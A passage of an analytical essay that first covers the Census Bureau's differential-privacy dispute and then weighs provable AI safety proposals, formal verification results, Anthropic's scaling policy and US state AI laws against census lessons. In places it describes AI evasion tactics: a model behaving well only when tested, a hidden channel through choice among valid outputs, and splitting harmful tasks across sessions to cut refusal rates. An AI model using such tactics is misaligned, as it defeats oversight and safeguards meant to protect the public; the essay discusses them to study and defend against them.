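| Agreement with an outside party | Data agreements with 12 states that require noise | The Bureau and the state together |
| Law that states a goal | Title 13 | Only Congress can change the goal, but officials can change the method |
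| Law that states a measurable test | None | Only Congress |
| Noise in published files | The 2020 tables | Nobody, though new releases can bypass it |

The Bureau's agreements with the 12 states specify noise infusion, so it is continuing to use that method for the affected job statistics until the parties renegotiate. Census respondents had no such agreement. A federal law carrying criminal penalties protects their data, but the Bureau had chosen the method it used to comply with that law, and the order ended its use.

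Congress intended the Evidence Act, a law on the use of federal data, to provide something firmer than case-by-case judgment. The act directs the White House budget office to issue standards for classifying how sensitive each data product is, with public risk assessments to support decisions to release it. The Data Foundation reports that the office had not issued the rule setting these standards as of July 2026. The lawyers who review products under the new order therefore have no public measure of acceptable risk to apply.

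It would be better to write a threat test into law than to mandate differential privacy. The test could limit how much better than guesswork an attacker may do, and the law could leave the choice of method open. A 2018 statute mandating differential privacy might have locked in the early TopDown algorithm, which seriously distorted the data for small places, and prevented the Bureau from fixing those distortions. The law could also require the agency to publish the test results and then wait six months before replacing one method with another. Lutnick could still have preferred coarsening under such a law, but he would have had to show that coarsened tables passed the test.

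This would not make a guarantee permanent, since Congress could repeal the test or set the limit so high that it means nothing. It would also make officials who want to strengthen the protection wait as long as those who want to weaken it.

The ban has no firmer basis than the policy it replaced, and NPR notes that a new administration could revoke it before the 2030 census. But the next president takes office in January 2029, about fifteen months before census day, and the National Academies wanted a complete plan for protecting the 2030 data by 2027 or 2028. If the Bureau regained the right to use differential privacy that late, it would again have to adopt it in a hurry, with fewer of the staff who learned how in 2020.

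## What provable AI safety proposals promise, and what has been proved

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that powerful AI systems are safe before anyone relies on them. Such a proof would have to cover the system's effects on the world, which are much harder to describe mathematically than the effect of one census record on a set of tables. So far, researchers have mostly proved narrower claims, many of them about ordinary software.

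### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Developers now check advanced models mainly by testing them and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that such checks cannot rule out failures that nobody has found. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

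Their alternative has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- The specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it fails to. If neither is possible, an estimate of that limit is acceptable under the framework, provided that the estimate approaches the correct value as computing time increases.

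Two of the framework's 17 authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, made a stronger claim in 2023. The title of their paper called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI here means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. They proposed proofs that would cover even the physics of computer chips. Their examples included DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably stops working outside a permitted area. The 2024 framework includes these ideas and also argues that its general approach is necessary, but it allows for uncertain models and weaker guarantees.

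### A controller for a water tank

Suppose a small neural network controls how much water a tank releases each hour. The tank overflows at 10 metres.

The world model is one equation, in which the next hour's water level equals the current level plus the inflow minus the release. The engineers assume only that the inflow raises the water by 0 to 1.5 metres an hour, except in an extreme storm, which has at most a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any hour.

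The specification is that the water must stay below 10 metres for a whole year with a probability of at least 99 percent.

If the tank starts the year at 8 metres or lower, the verifier can reason as follows:

1. An hour that starts at 8 metres or lower is safe without an extreme storm. Even if all the inflow arrives before any water leaves, the level reaches only 9.5 metres.
2. For the next hour to start at 8 metres or lower as well, the controller must release at least the current level minus 6.5 metres. At a level of 8 metres, that means releasing 1.5 metres of water.
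3. The controller must obey this rule at every level from 0 to 8 metres, and no test can try infinitely many levels. But suppose its release never changes by more than 3 centimetres when the level changes by one. The verifier can then divide the range into 800 bands, each a centimetre wide, and test only the middle of each. Elsewhere in a band, the release can be at most 1.5 centimetres lower and the requirement at most 0.5 centimetres higher. A controller that beats the requirement by 2 centimetres at all 800 midpoints therefore meets it everywhere.
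4. Only an extreme storm can now make the tank overflow. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of such a storm is at most 8,760 in a million, or 0.88 percent. The controller meets the specification.

A flaw in any part can still leave the town at risk. If extreme storms are a hundred times more likely than assumed, the same argument shows only that the chance of an overflow is below 88 percent, even though every step of the original proof is still correct. If a large release floods the houses downstream, the specification is at fault because it covers only the tank.

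The model also leaves out accidents such as a jammed gate. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such gaps with a simple bound. If the model has at most a chance e of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe under the model should stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)^n. If each step is an hour and e is one in 100,000, the bound is 92 percent for a year and 99.98 percent for a day. Advocates therefore suggest guaranteeing an AI system for a short period and shutting it down unless it passes again.

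### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10. The last column applies their scale to the tank.

| Level | What the verifier does | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Runs ad hoc or standard tests | Try the controller at a few water levels |
| 3–5 | Generates tests automatically, and at the higher levels searches for failures | Simulate thousands of storms, concentrating on near misses |
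| 6–7 | Runs a search that would eventually cover every case | Keep trying new levels and storms indefinitely |
| 8 | Also calculates how much remains unchecked when the search stops | Report the share of cases not yet covered |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | The four steps above |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The four steps, if the 800 checks were also short enough to follow |

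They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. World models and specifications have their own scales. The scale for specifications runs from having no specification to having one that encodes everything people might want in every context. The tank's specification is near the middle, because engineers can write down a limited property like a water level by hand.

A high rank on one scale cannot make up for a low rank on another. For example, a flawless proof that uses an opaque, machine-trained simulator as its world model shows only that the guarantee holds in the simulator, which may not match the real world.

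### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Sceptics doubt that anyone can adequately model the settings in which advanced AI could do the most damage. They cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the landing software for internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

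Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating trillions of more complicated cells for years.

The framework's defenders reply that a model can be inexact as long as it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that could not. The tank model, for example, allowed any inflow up to 1.5 metres, so the proof didn't need a weather forecast. Engineers can also install a monitor that compares measurements with the model and hands control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree.

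A backup can remove the need to prove anything about the AI. For example, a small program could calculate the highest water level that each release proposed by the AI could lead to. If that level is above 8 metres, the program overrides the AI and releases 2 metres of water. The proof is then about the small program, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network.

A monitor seems useful even if the guarantee is real, despite some critics' objection that it would then be pointless. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can catch some cases in which they fail. But a monitor helps only if the backup has time to act and can still make the situation safe.

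The defenders' reply is persuasive for tanks and perhaps power grids, but much less so for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possibilities, all of which the verifier must check. But somebody might do almost anything after talking to a chatbot, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every answer. Sceptics asked how the framework would cope with AI that can manipulate people, and how much valuable work would remain if such AI were used only for tasks whose results people can verify.

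Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models must be possible if AI is dangerous, because an AI system could carry out a complicated plan only if it could predict the results. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The AI's predictions might also come from a model that no person can inspect.

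Proponents of provable safety make a stronger argument when they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. A sceptic can dispute the stated assumption about the one-in-a-million storm, but a developer who relies on testing may never have written down an equivalent one.

Another complaint is that advocates use well-understood systems to show that guarantees are feasible, and general-purpose AI to show that they are urgent. The framework's own examples partly support this. They range from translating computer code, where researchers can state the requirements quite precisely, to stabilising the climate. The proposed world model for the climate example is "a model of complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes", which describes a research field rather than a specific model.

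### Whether anyone can specify harm

Writing the specification is a separate problem, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as complaints from users, but a capable system might then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

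Critics point out that misinformation is at least as difficult to define. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody posts it with the wrong date.

Defenders answer that engineers can often specify something narrower. For example, a rule that a DNA synthesiser must refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require a definition of harm. Such a guarantee would be useful and far more realistic than simulating a human body. But it would not stop somebody from making a new pathogen, which is one of the dangers that make people want guarantees for advanced AI.

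Even a good specification can let an untrustworthy AI choose among several acceptable answers. If 1,024 different designs would pass the verifier, the AI's choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information, perhaps as a message to another system. Defenders propose requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification. The AI could then only supply that answer or decline, so its response could carry at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one right answer, so this requirement would probably suit mathematics better than engineering. Where it is too strict, developers could cap the number of acceptable answers.

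### Whether proofs carry over to machines

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying sensors, memory and processors too, and requiring each to reveal any failure or tampering. Sceptics reply that no physical machine has such a proof today, even though these proofs would have been very valuable long before anyone worried about advanced AI.

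*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building documented arguments that an AI system is safe, treats the match between the verified model and the real system as a test of the evidence, so a correct proof about the wrong model would fail.

The history of bridges suggests a more modest use for proofs. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with reducing the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will stand, but they can show that its design follows rules that have worked before. If they supplied a machine-checkable proof that the design follows those rules, the town paying for the bridge could verify it without trusting them. Proving compliance in this way is probably the most realistic form of the proposal for physical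 systems, though it depends on experience that doesn't yet exist for the most advanced AI.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas, with £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. It aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs first.

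The programme changed direction in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped its next round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

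According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, one reason for the second change was that events had ruled out a possibility the original plan allowed for, that developers would keep high-risk AI from the public. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser.

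The programme's main aim has shifted from controlling what powerful AI could do to strengthening the systems that AI might attack. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Proofs could help a great deal here because software is much easier to model than a city, but a secure firewall does not make the AI itself any safer.

The work is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory teams as active and others as closed. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product for AI to verify, with proposals due by October 31, 2026. A separate team will use AI tools to attack the products.

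Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the tank example, the engineers may be content with a 99 percent chance of a year without an overflow, while people living beside the tank might want 99.99 percent. Under the framework's definition, such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann wants processes in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and is interested in mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences. The goal is specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

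Ammann presents this as an open problem and says institutions must also remain accountable and open to challenge once the technology is in use. The thesis doesn't specify who would make the decision if the groups disagreed, or how residents could appeal.

### What has been proved

The table lists some of the main results and whether they concern the behaviour of an AI system.

| System | What the proof covers | Behaviour of an AI system? |
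|---|---|---|
| Some controllers for robots and drones | Avoiding collisions, or staying within safe limits, in a modelled environment | Yes, where the controller uses AI, but only for a narrow task |
| 239 test programs for 123 software libraries | Finishing without a crash | No |
| The zlib compression code in the Linux operating system | Following the published standard | No |
| VaultGemma, a language model | The influence of one stretch of training text | No, only privacy |

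The results for controllers are closest to what the framework promises. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write safety specifications for such systems. No result in the table shows that a general-purpose AI model is honest or will refuse to help with an attack.

The library proofs are the largest recent advance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write them. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a small but critical piece of software, took 20 person-years.

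The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since trying every eight-byte input at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. Claude instead proved that each test program would finish normally on every input up to a size limit.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for inputs below 64 megabytes. They cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. They assume that a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux is accurate.

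A library can therefore appear on the list even though much of it remains unverified. The proofs don't cover functions that the tests never use, and a program that runs several threads could still fail. The proofs also don't show that the libraries give correct answers, so an image decoder that never crashed would pass even if it output the wrong image.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the written standard for that compression format. This result is much stronger because the standard describes what the output should be. The proof was possible because engineers had agreed on a precise standard long before, and they have not agreed on one for good advice or honest answers.

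OpenNET puts the library proofs at about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them because the proof checker Rocq can check every step. If Claude makes a mistake in a proof, Rocq rejects the proof. People can therefore use an AI system they don't fully trust to write proofs, provided they can trust the checker, the model of the computer and the specification.

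Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. Trying to write a proof was useful even where the original code was faulty.

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux program on x86. Like Claude's library proofs, the proof applies to the compiled program, so it holds even if the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, has bugs.

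These results answer one of the older doubts about the framework, that proofs would require too much expert labour. Deciding what to prove is now harder. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate one of the company's software toolkits into formal languages. This quickly produced 16 sets of proposed fixes, but Tolmach and Klaus point out that it did not show the toolkit to be correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification.

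In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many things. A buyer who sees the phrase should ask which property the proof covers, for which inputs and on what hardware.

### A privacy guarantee for a language model

Google trained VaultGemma, an AI model released in 2025, with differential privacy. This formally guarantees that training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one piece of the training data had been different. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each piece can change the model at every step of training, and then adding random noise.

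VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each stretch of text. It limits how much the model can reveal about a woman's phone number if the number appears in only one stretch, but the limit is much looser if it appears in 50, as it was for a family with several census records.

This makes the guarantee hard to translate into a promise to a person. It may give strong protection to someone who has written one online comment and almost none to someone whose address appears on hundreds of websites. People can't easily find out how many stretches of the training data mention them.

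The guarantee also does not cover other aspects of the model's behavior. It would hold for a model that gave dangerous medical advice, as long as the advice did not depend too heavily on any one stretch of text.

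## Which census lessons carry over to AI guarantees

Few writers have compared proposals for provable AI safety with the 2020 census, so the parallels are mostly untested inferences. The lessons about managing a guarantee carry over well. An institution has to explain the number, list the exceptions, find out who the guarantee leaves worse off and settle who decides. But the theorems that made differential privacy convenient mostly have no counterpart for the behaviour of AI systems.

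### What one chance in a million means

Suppose a developer proves that an AI assistant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions each time somebody uses it. This guarantee needs to be translated into practical consequences just as much as the census's ε = 19.61 does, even though it sounds much safer. Multiplying the chance per use by a billion uses gives an expected total of up to 1,000 failures.

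| Who wants to know | Uses | What the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends one request | 1 | 1 chance in a million of a failure |
| Someone who uses it ten times a day for a year | 3,650 | 1 chance in 274 |
| A hospital whose staff use it heavily for a year | 200,000 | 1 chance in 5 |
| A regulator responsible for all users | 1 billion | 1,000 expected failures |

An expected 1,000 failures could mean about 1,000 scattered ones, or a 1-in-1,000 chance that a trick spreads online and causes a million in a week. Both fit the same bound, but a government would prepare for them very differently.

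The developer must also define a use, just as the Census Bureau had to define a record. If a bound of one in a million covers each step of a task and the assistant takes 500 steps, the limit for the whole task is one in 2,000. It also matters whether the bound is an average over ordinary requests or holds separately for every possible request. An average gives no protection against somebody who finds a request that works every time and shares it. A bound on every request would be much stronger, but a person who made a million independent attempts could still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

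Testing can hardly support such small numbers. A self-driving car would need to cover about three million miles without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that one million miles without a failure makes such a rate probable, but a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure.

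*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between small tests and billions of requests by estimating how likely each test request is to produce a bad response, then extrapolating from the riskiest ones. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the tests used. Such a forecast could warn a developer of trouble, but it is not a proof, because the trend might not continue.

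A user could decide from the table whether to rely on the assistant, and the hospital could arrange a second check. But the table has no row for people who might be harmed by somebody else's use. If the danger is a new pathogen, those people need to know how often anyone's use could lead to an outbreak. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more suitable format, in which society sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size.

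The census lesson therefore carries over, and the translation is somewhat easier than it was for ε, because people can picture a failure.

### Exemptions as exact figures

The Bureau's proof did not cover the figures it published exactly. Exemptions can likewise leave some uses of an AI system outside its guarantee. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, describes "classifier guards", which block dangerous content, and allows exemptions from them for trusted users. A vaccine researcher may well need one. Businesses that build products on a model may also want to relax some safeguards or connect the model to tools the developer never analysed.

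A small share of exempt uses can cause more failures than all the others combined. If one use in 1,000 is exempt, the bound covers 999 million of the billion uses and allows 999 expected failures among them. If the million exempt uses fail one time in 100, they add 10,000 expected failures.

Exceptions are also more dangerous for AI than they were in the census. The Bureau fixed its list of exceptions before it published anything, and an outsider could not add to it by stealing a password. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions from an AI model will look for an exempt account. The developer should therefore state, next to the bound, how many uses are exempt and how it checks them.

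### Restrictions and the people who bear them

Noise in the census mattered most to small places and small racial groups. The restrictions that make an AI system provable will also affect some people more than others. In the water tank example, keeping the level at or below 8 metres leaves a fifth of the tank unused, which could hurt farmers who need the stored water in a dry year.

Averages can hide such harms. If virologists send one request in 1,000, a filter could refuse half of their legitimate requests while wrongly refusing only one request in 2,000 overall. A developer could truthfully report the overall rate, and most readers would think the filter harmless.

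The Bureau's demonstration data suggests a remedy. Before imposing a restriction, a developer could run it on past requests, with the users' permission, and show each profession what it would have blocked. The response would probably be as lopsided as it was in the census. The virologists would complain, while the people a pathogen might infect would not know their safety was under discussion. The developer would also have a reason to give way that the Bureau did not, because AI customers can move to a competitor with looser rules, whereas data users had only one census.

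### Setting the limit

A proof can show that a risk is below one in a million, but not that one in a million is acceptable. For census data, the Data Foundation argues that officials answerable to the public should decide how much risk to accept, and statisticians should choose the method that meets this target with the least damage. It warns that technical experts can end up making decisions about values because nobody else realises that the decisions are theirs to make.

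This division applies equally to AI, where companies have come to make many such decisions. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgment on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The committee that set the census's privacy-loss budget was also internal, but it at least belonged to a public agency with a legal duty to the people it counted.

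Agreeing on the tests beforehand is harder for AI than it was for the census. Anthropic tried to do this by fixing capability levels that would trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The Bureau's staff had an easier task because the 2010 tables did not change while they studied them.

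### Changes after the proof

Nothing people do to the published census figures can weaken the privacy guarantee, because they have no access to the confidential records. A guarantee about an AI system lacks this protection, because retraining changes the system that the proof describes, and a new tool allows actions that the proof does not cover.

Privacy guarantees for AI models are an exception. If Google trained VaultGemma further on new text, the limit on what the model reveals about the original text would still hold, as long as Google did not use the original text again.

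Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show how much difference a tool can make. They study agents in which a language model repeatedly asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. Their argument builds on the halting problem, a famous result that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish:

1. Take any harmless program P and a dangerous program Q.
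2. Build an agent that runs P, then runs Q if P finishes.
3. The agent does something dangerous only if P finishes.
4. A method that could tell whether any agent is safe could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

The paper's title is stronger than this argument supports. The argument rules out a method that works for every agent, but a developer needs a proof for only one. The developer can also make that agent easy to analyse, for example by giving it three simple tools and no ability to run its own programs. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, although Franco and Gershenson prove that it remains intractable in general.

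Their result explains why a proof about a verified agent may no longer hold once a developer adds a general tool for running code. The developer should assume that the old proof doesn't apply until someone has redone it. Now that AI can write machine-checked proofs, redoing them after each update may become practical for narrow properties. The public would then need to know which version of the system the latest proof covers.

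### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

The Bureau could limit the total privacy loss by adding up the losses from separate tables, and the limit held however an attacker combined them. Some AI risks can be added up too. If one component has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing and another has at most a two-in-a-million chance, the chance that either fails is at most three in a million. Backups can reduce the risk much further. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses.

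However, these rules cover only the failures that somebody defined for each component. The simplest counterexample in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) has a forbidden ability that requires two other abilities at once, and two agents that have one each. One agent might be able to read a hospital's patient records but not send them out, while the other can send email but not read the records. Neither agent can leak a record alone, but if they can exchange messages, together they can leak every record in the hospital.

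Census tables that each seem safe to publish can reveal personal information when combined. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much each table adds to what an observer can learn about a person, even if the observer already has all the other tables. A proof that one AI agent is safe may assume that no other agent is helping it, in which case the proof doesn't cover agents that work together.

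Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent of those involving several tools included a step that needed more than one ability at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not how often they are dangerous. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods.

Franco and Gershenson cite more direct evidence of danger, from experiments by Kothamasu and others. AI models refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of harmful tasks when they received each task whole. When the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking pieces and submitted each piece in a separate session, the models refused only 5.5 to 16.6 percent.

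A developer can instead check the combined system. Spera's method starts with the agents' combined abilities, adds whatever those abilities make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden ability never appears, the combination is safe under the model. The calculation is fast, but someone must first write down every rule by which abilities combine, and a single missing rule could make a dangerous combination look safe.

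### What the guarantee assumes about the world

Differential privacy makes no assumption about what an attacker knows, so its guarantee holds even against an attacker who uses data that companies will not collect until 2040. It does assume that the random numbers stay secret and the code is correct, but the Bureau largely controlled both. The water tank proof, by contrast, depends on the weather, which no developer controls.

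Such assumptions can become false without any change to the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety record. People can also break an assumption on purpose, for example by opening a dam upstream to flood the town without touching the tank's controller.

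Franco and Gershenson add that the guaranteed safe AI framework can protect people only from dangers that someone has specified. An AI guarantee therefore needs an expiry date and continuous checks on its assumptions, while the noise in the 2020 census tables needs neither.

### Failures that nobody notices

Data users could quickly see the damage from census noise. A demographer who found a block where the data showed occupied homes but no residents could report the block and its figures. But a false assurance about AI might go unnoticed until an accident.

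Suppose a developer promises that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in 10,000 a year, but the true figure is one in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 90 percent, compared with at least 99.9 percent if the promise were true. Ten quiet years would therefore shift the odds toward the promised figure by a factor of only about 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the developer was right.

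The census's privacy protections had the same weakness, since people may never learn that a stranger has worked out their answers. An AI developer could provide earlier evidence by publishing near misses, such as how often a backup had to override the AI.

### Who would check an AI guarantee

US state officials are among the most likely recipients of an AI guarantee, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper, finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits.

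California's SB 53 took effect first. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) impose nearly the same duties. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, single out New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's law.

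| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
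| Formal proof or numerical risk limit | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A developer can therefore use tests and written arguments to comply. Illinois auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checks that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could similarly have confirmed that the Census Bureau used ρ = 2.63 without asking whether 2.63 was a good choice.

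The auditor may see the developer's full documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the copy it sends to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the complete report. If the developer removed the world model behind a formal guarantee, officials could learn that a proof existed without learning what it assumed, and might then be unable to assess the guarantee.

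The New York and Illinois laws also have exceptions. They define catastrophic risk to include certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but they exclude lawful activity of the federal government. So a developer's framework could apparently omit a lawful federal use of its model, however dangerous.

The laws may be more useful against exaggerated claims. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break them by calling a whole model "provably safe" when the proof covers only one component.

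### A promise its maker withdrew

In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. In February 2026, it dropped that unilateral commitment and moved some of the strictest safeguards to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says in the new policy that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

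Its main reason was that a developer pausing alone might fall behind less careful competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it would not follow, and they note that it did not weaken its existing safeguards. They also report that some people lost trust in the company's commitments. The new policy introduced regular risk reports, but these still rely largely on self-reporting.

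The pause commitment was a policy, not a formal guarantee, but a proof would not have made it last longer, because a developer can stop using the system that a theorem describes. Under the February policy, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

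The state laws would not prevent a similar change to a legally required framework. New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but all three states let the developer rewrite it without permission. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

AI developers compete with one another, whereas the Census Bureau had no rival that could attract data users by publishing a more accurate census with less privacy. A developer that keeps a burdensome promise may lose customers to one that made no such promise. A legal test like the one suggested for census data would therefore work better for AI if it applied to every large developer.

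### A draft assurance statement

The draft below covers the water tank instead of a chatbot because harmful advice has no agreed definition. It uses the earlier proof that the chance of an overflow in any hour is at most one in a million. The other details are invented.

- Scope: "This guarantee covers version 4 of the AI controller on the Mill Road tank during 2027. It concerns only whether the tank overflows, and does not cover flooding from water that the controller releases."
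- Assumptions: "The water starts the year at 8 metres or lower. The sensors and the gate work. Except in an extreme storm, inflow raises the water by at most 1.5 metres an hour. An extreme storm has at most one chance in a million of occurring in any hour."
- Exceptions: "We promise nothing while staff operate the gate by hand, which they did for 40 hours last year, or afterwards until the water is back at 8 metres or lower. We also promise nothing if somebody tampers with the tank or the river."
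- Limit: "The chance of an overflow this year is less than 1 in 100. If you live beside the tank for 30 years under the same guarantee, the chance could reach about 1 in 4."
- Cost: "We keep the top fifth of the tank empty, so farms may receive less water in a dry year."
- Evidence: "Anyone can check the proof with free software. The storm figure is an estimate from a weather model. Our 60 years of records contain no extreme storm, but on their own they support only a yearly limit of about 5 percent. An engineer with no financial interest in the controller has reviewed the proof and the weather model."
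- Decider: "The town council chose the limit of 1 in 100 after a public hearing and has published its reasons. Until December 1, 2026, residents may ask the county engineer to send the decision back once."
- Withdrawal: "The guarantee stops immediately if anyone retrains the controller or connects it to another system, or if an assumption proves false. Staff will then operate the gate by hand, and we will tell every household at risk within a day. To end the guarantee for any other reason, the council must give six months' notice and show that the replacement meets the same limit."

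The 5 percent in the evidence entry comes from a standard rule of thumb. If an event has not occurred in n years, its yearly chance is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 60 years, that limit is 5 percent. The proof's limit, 0.88 percent, is nearly six times lower entirely because of the weather model. A resident who distrusts that model can use the 5 percent and ask the council for a taller tank.
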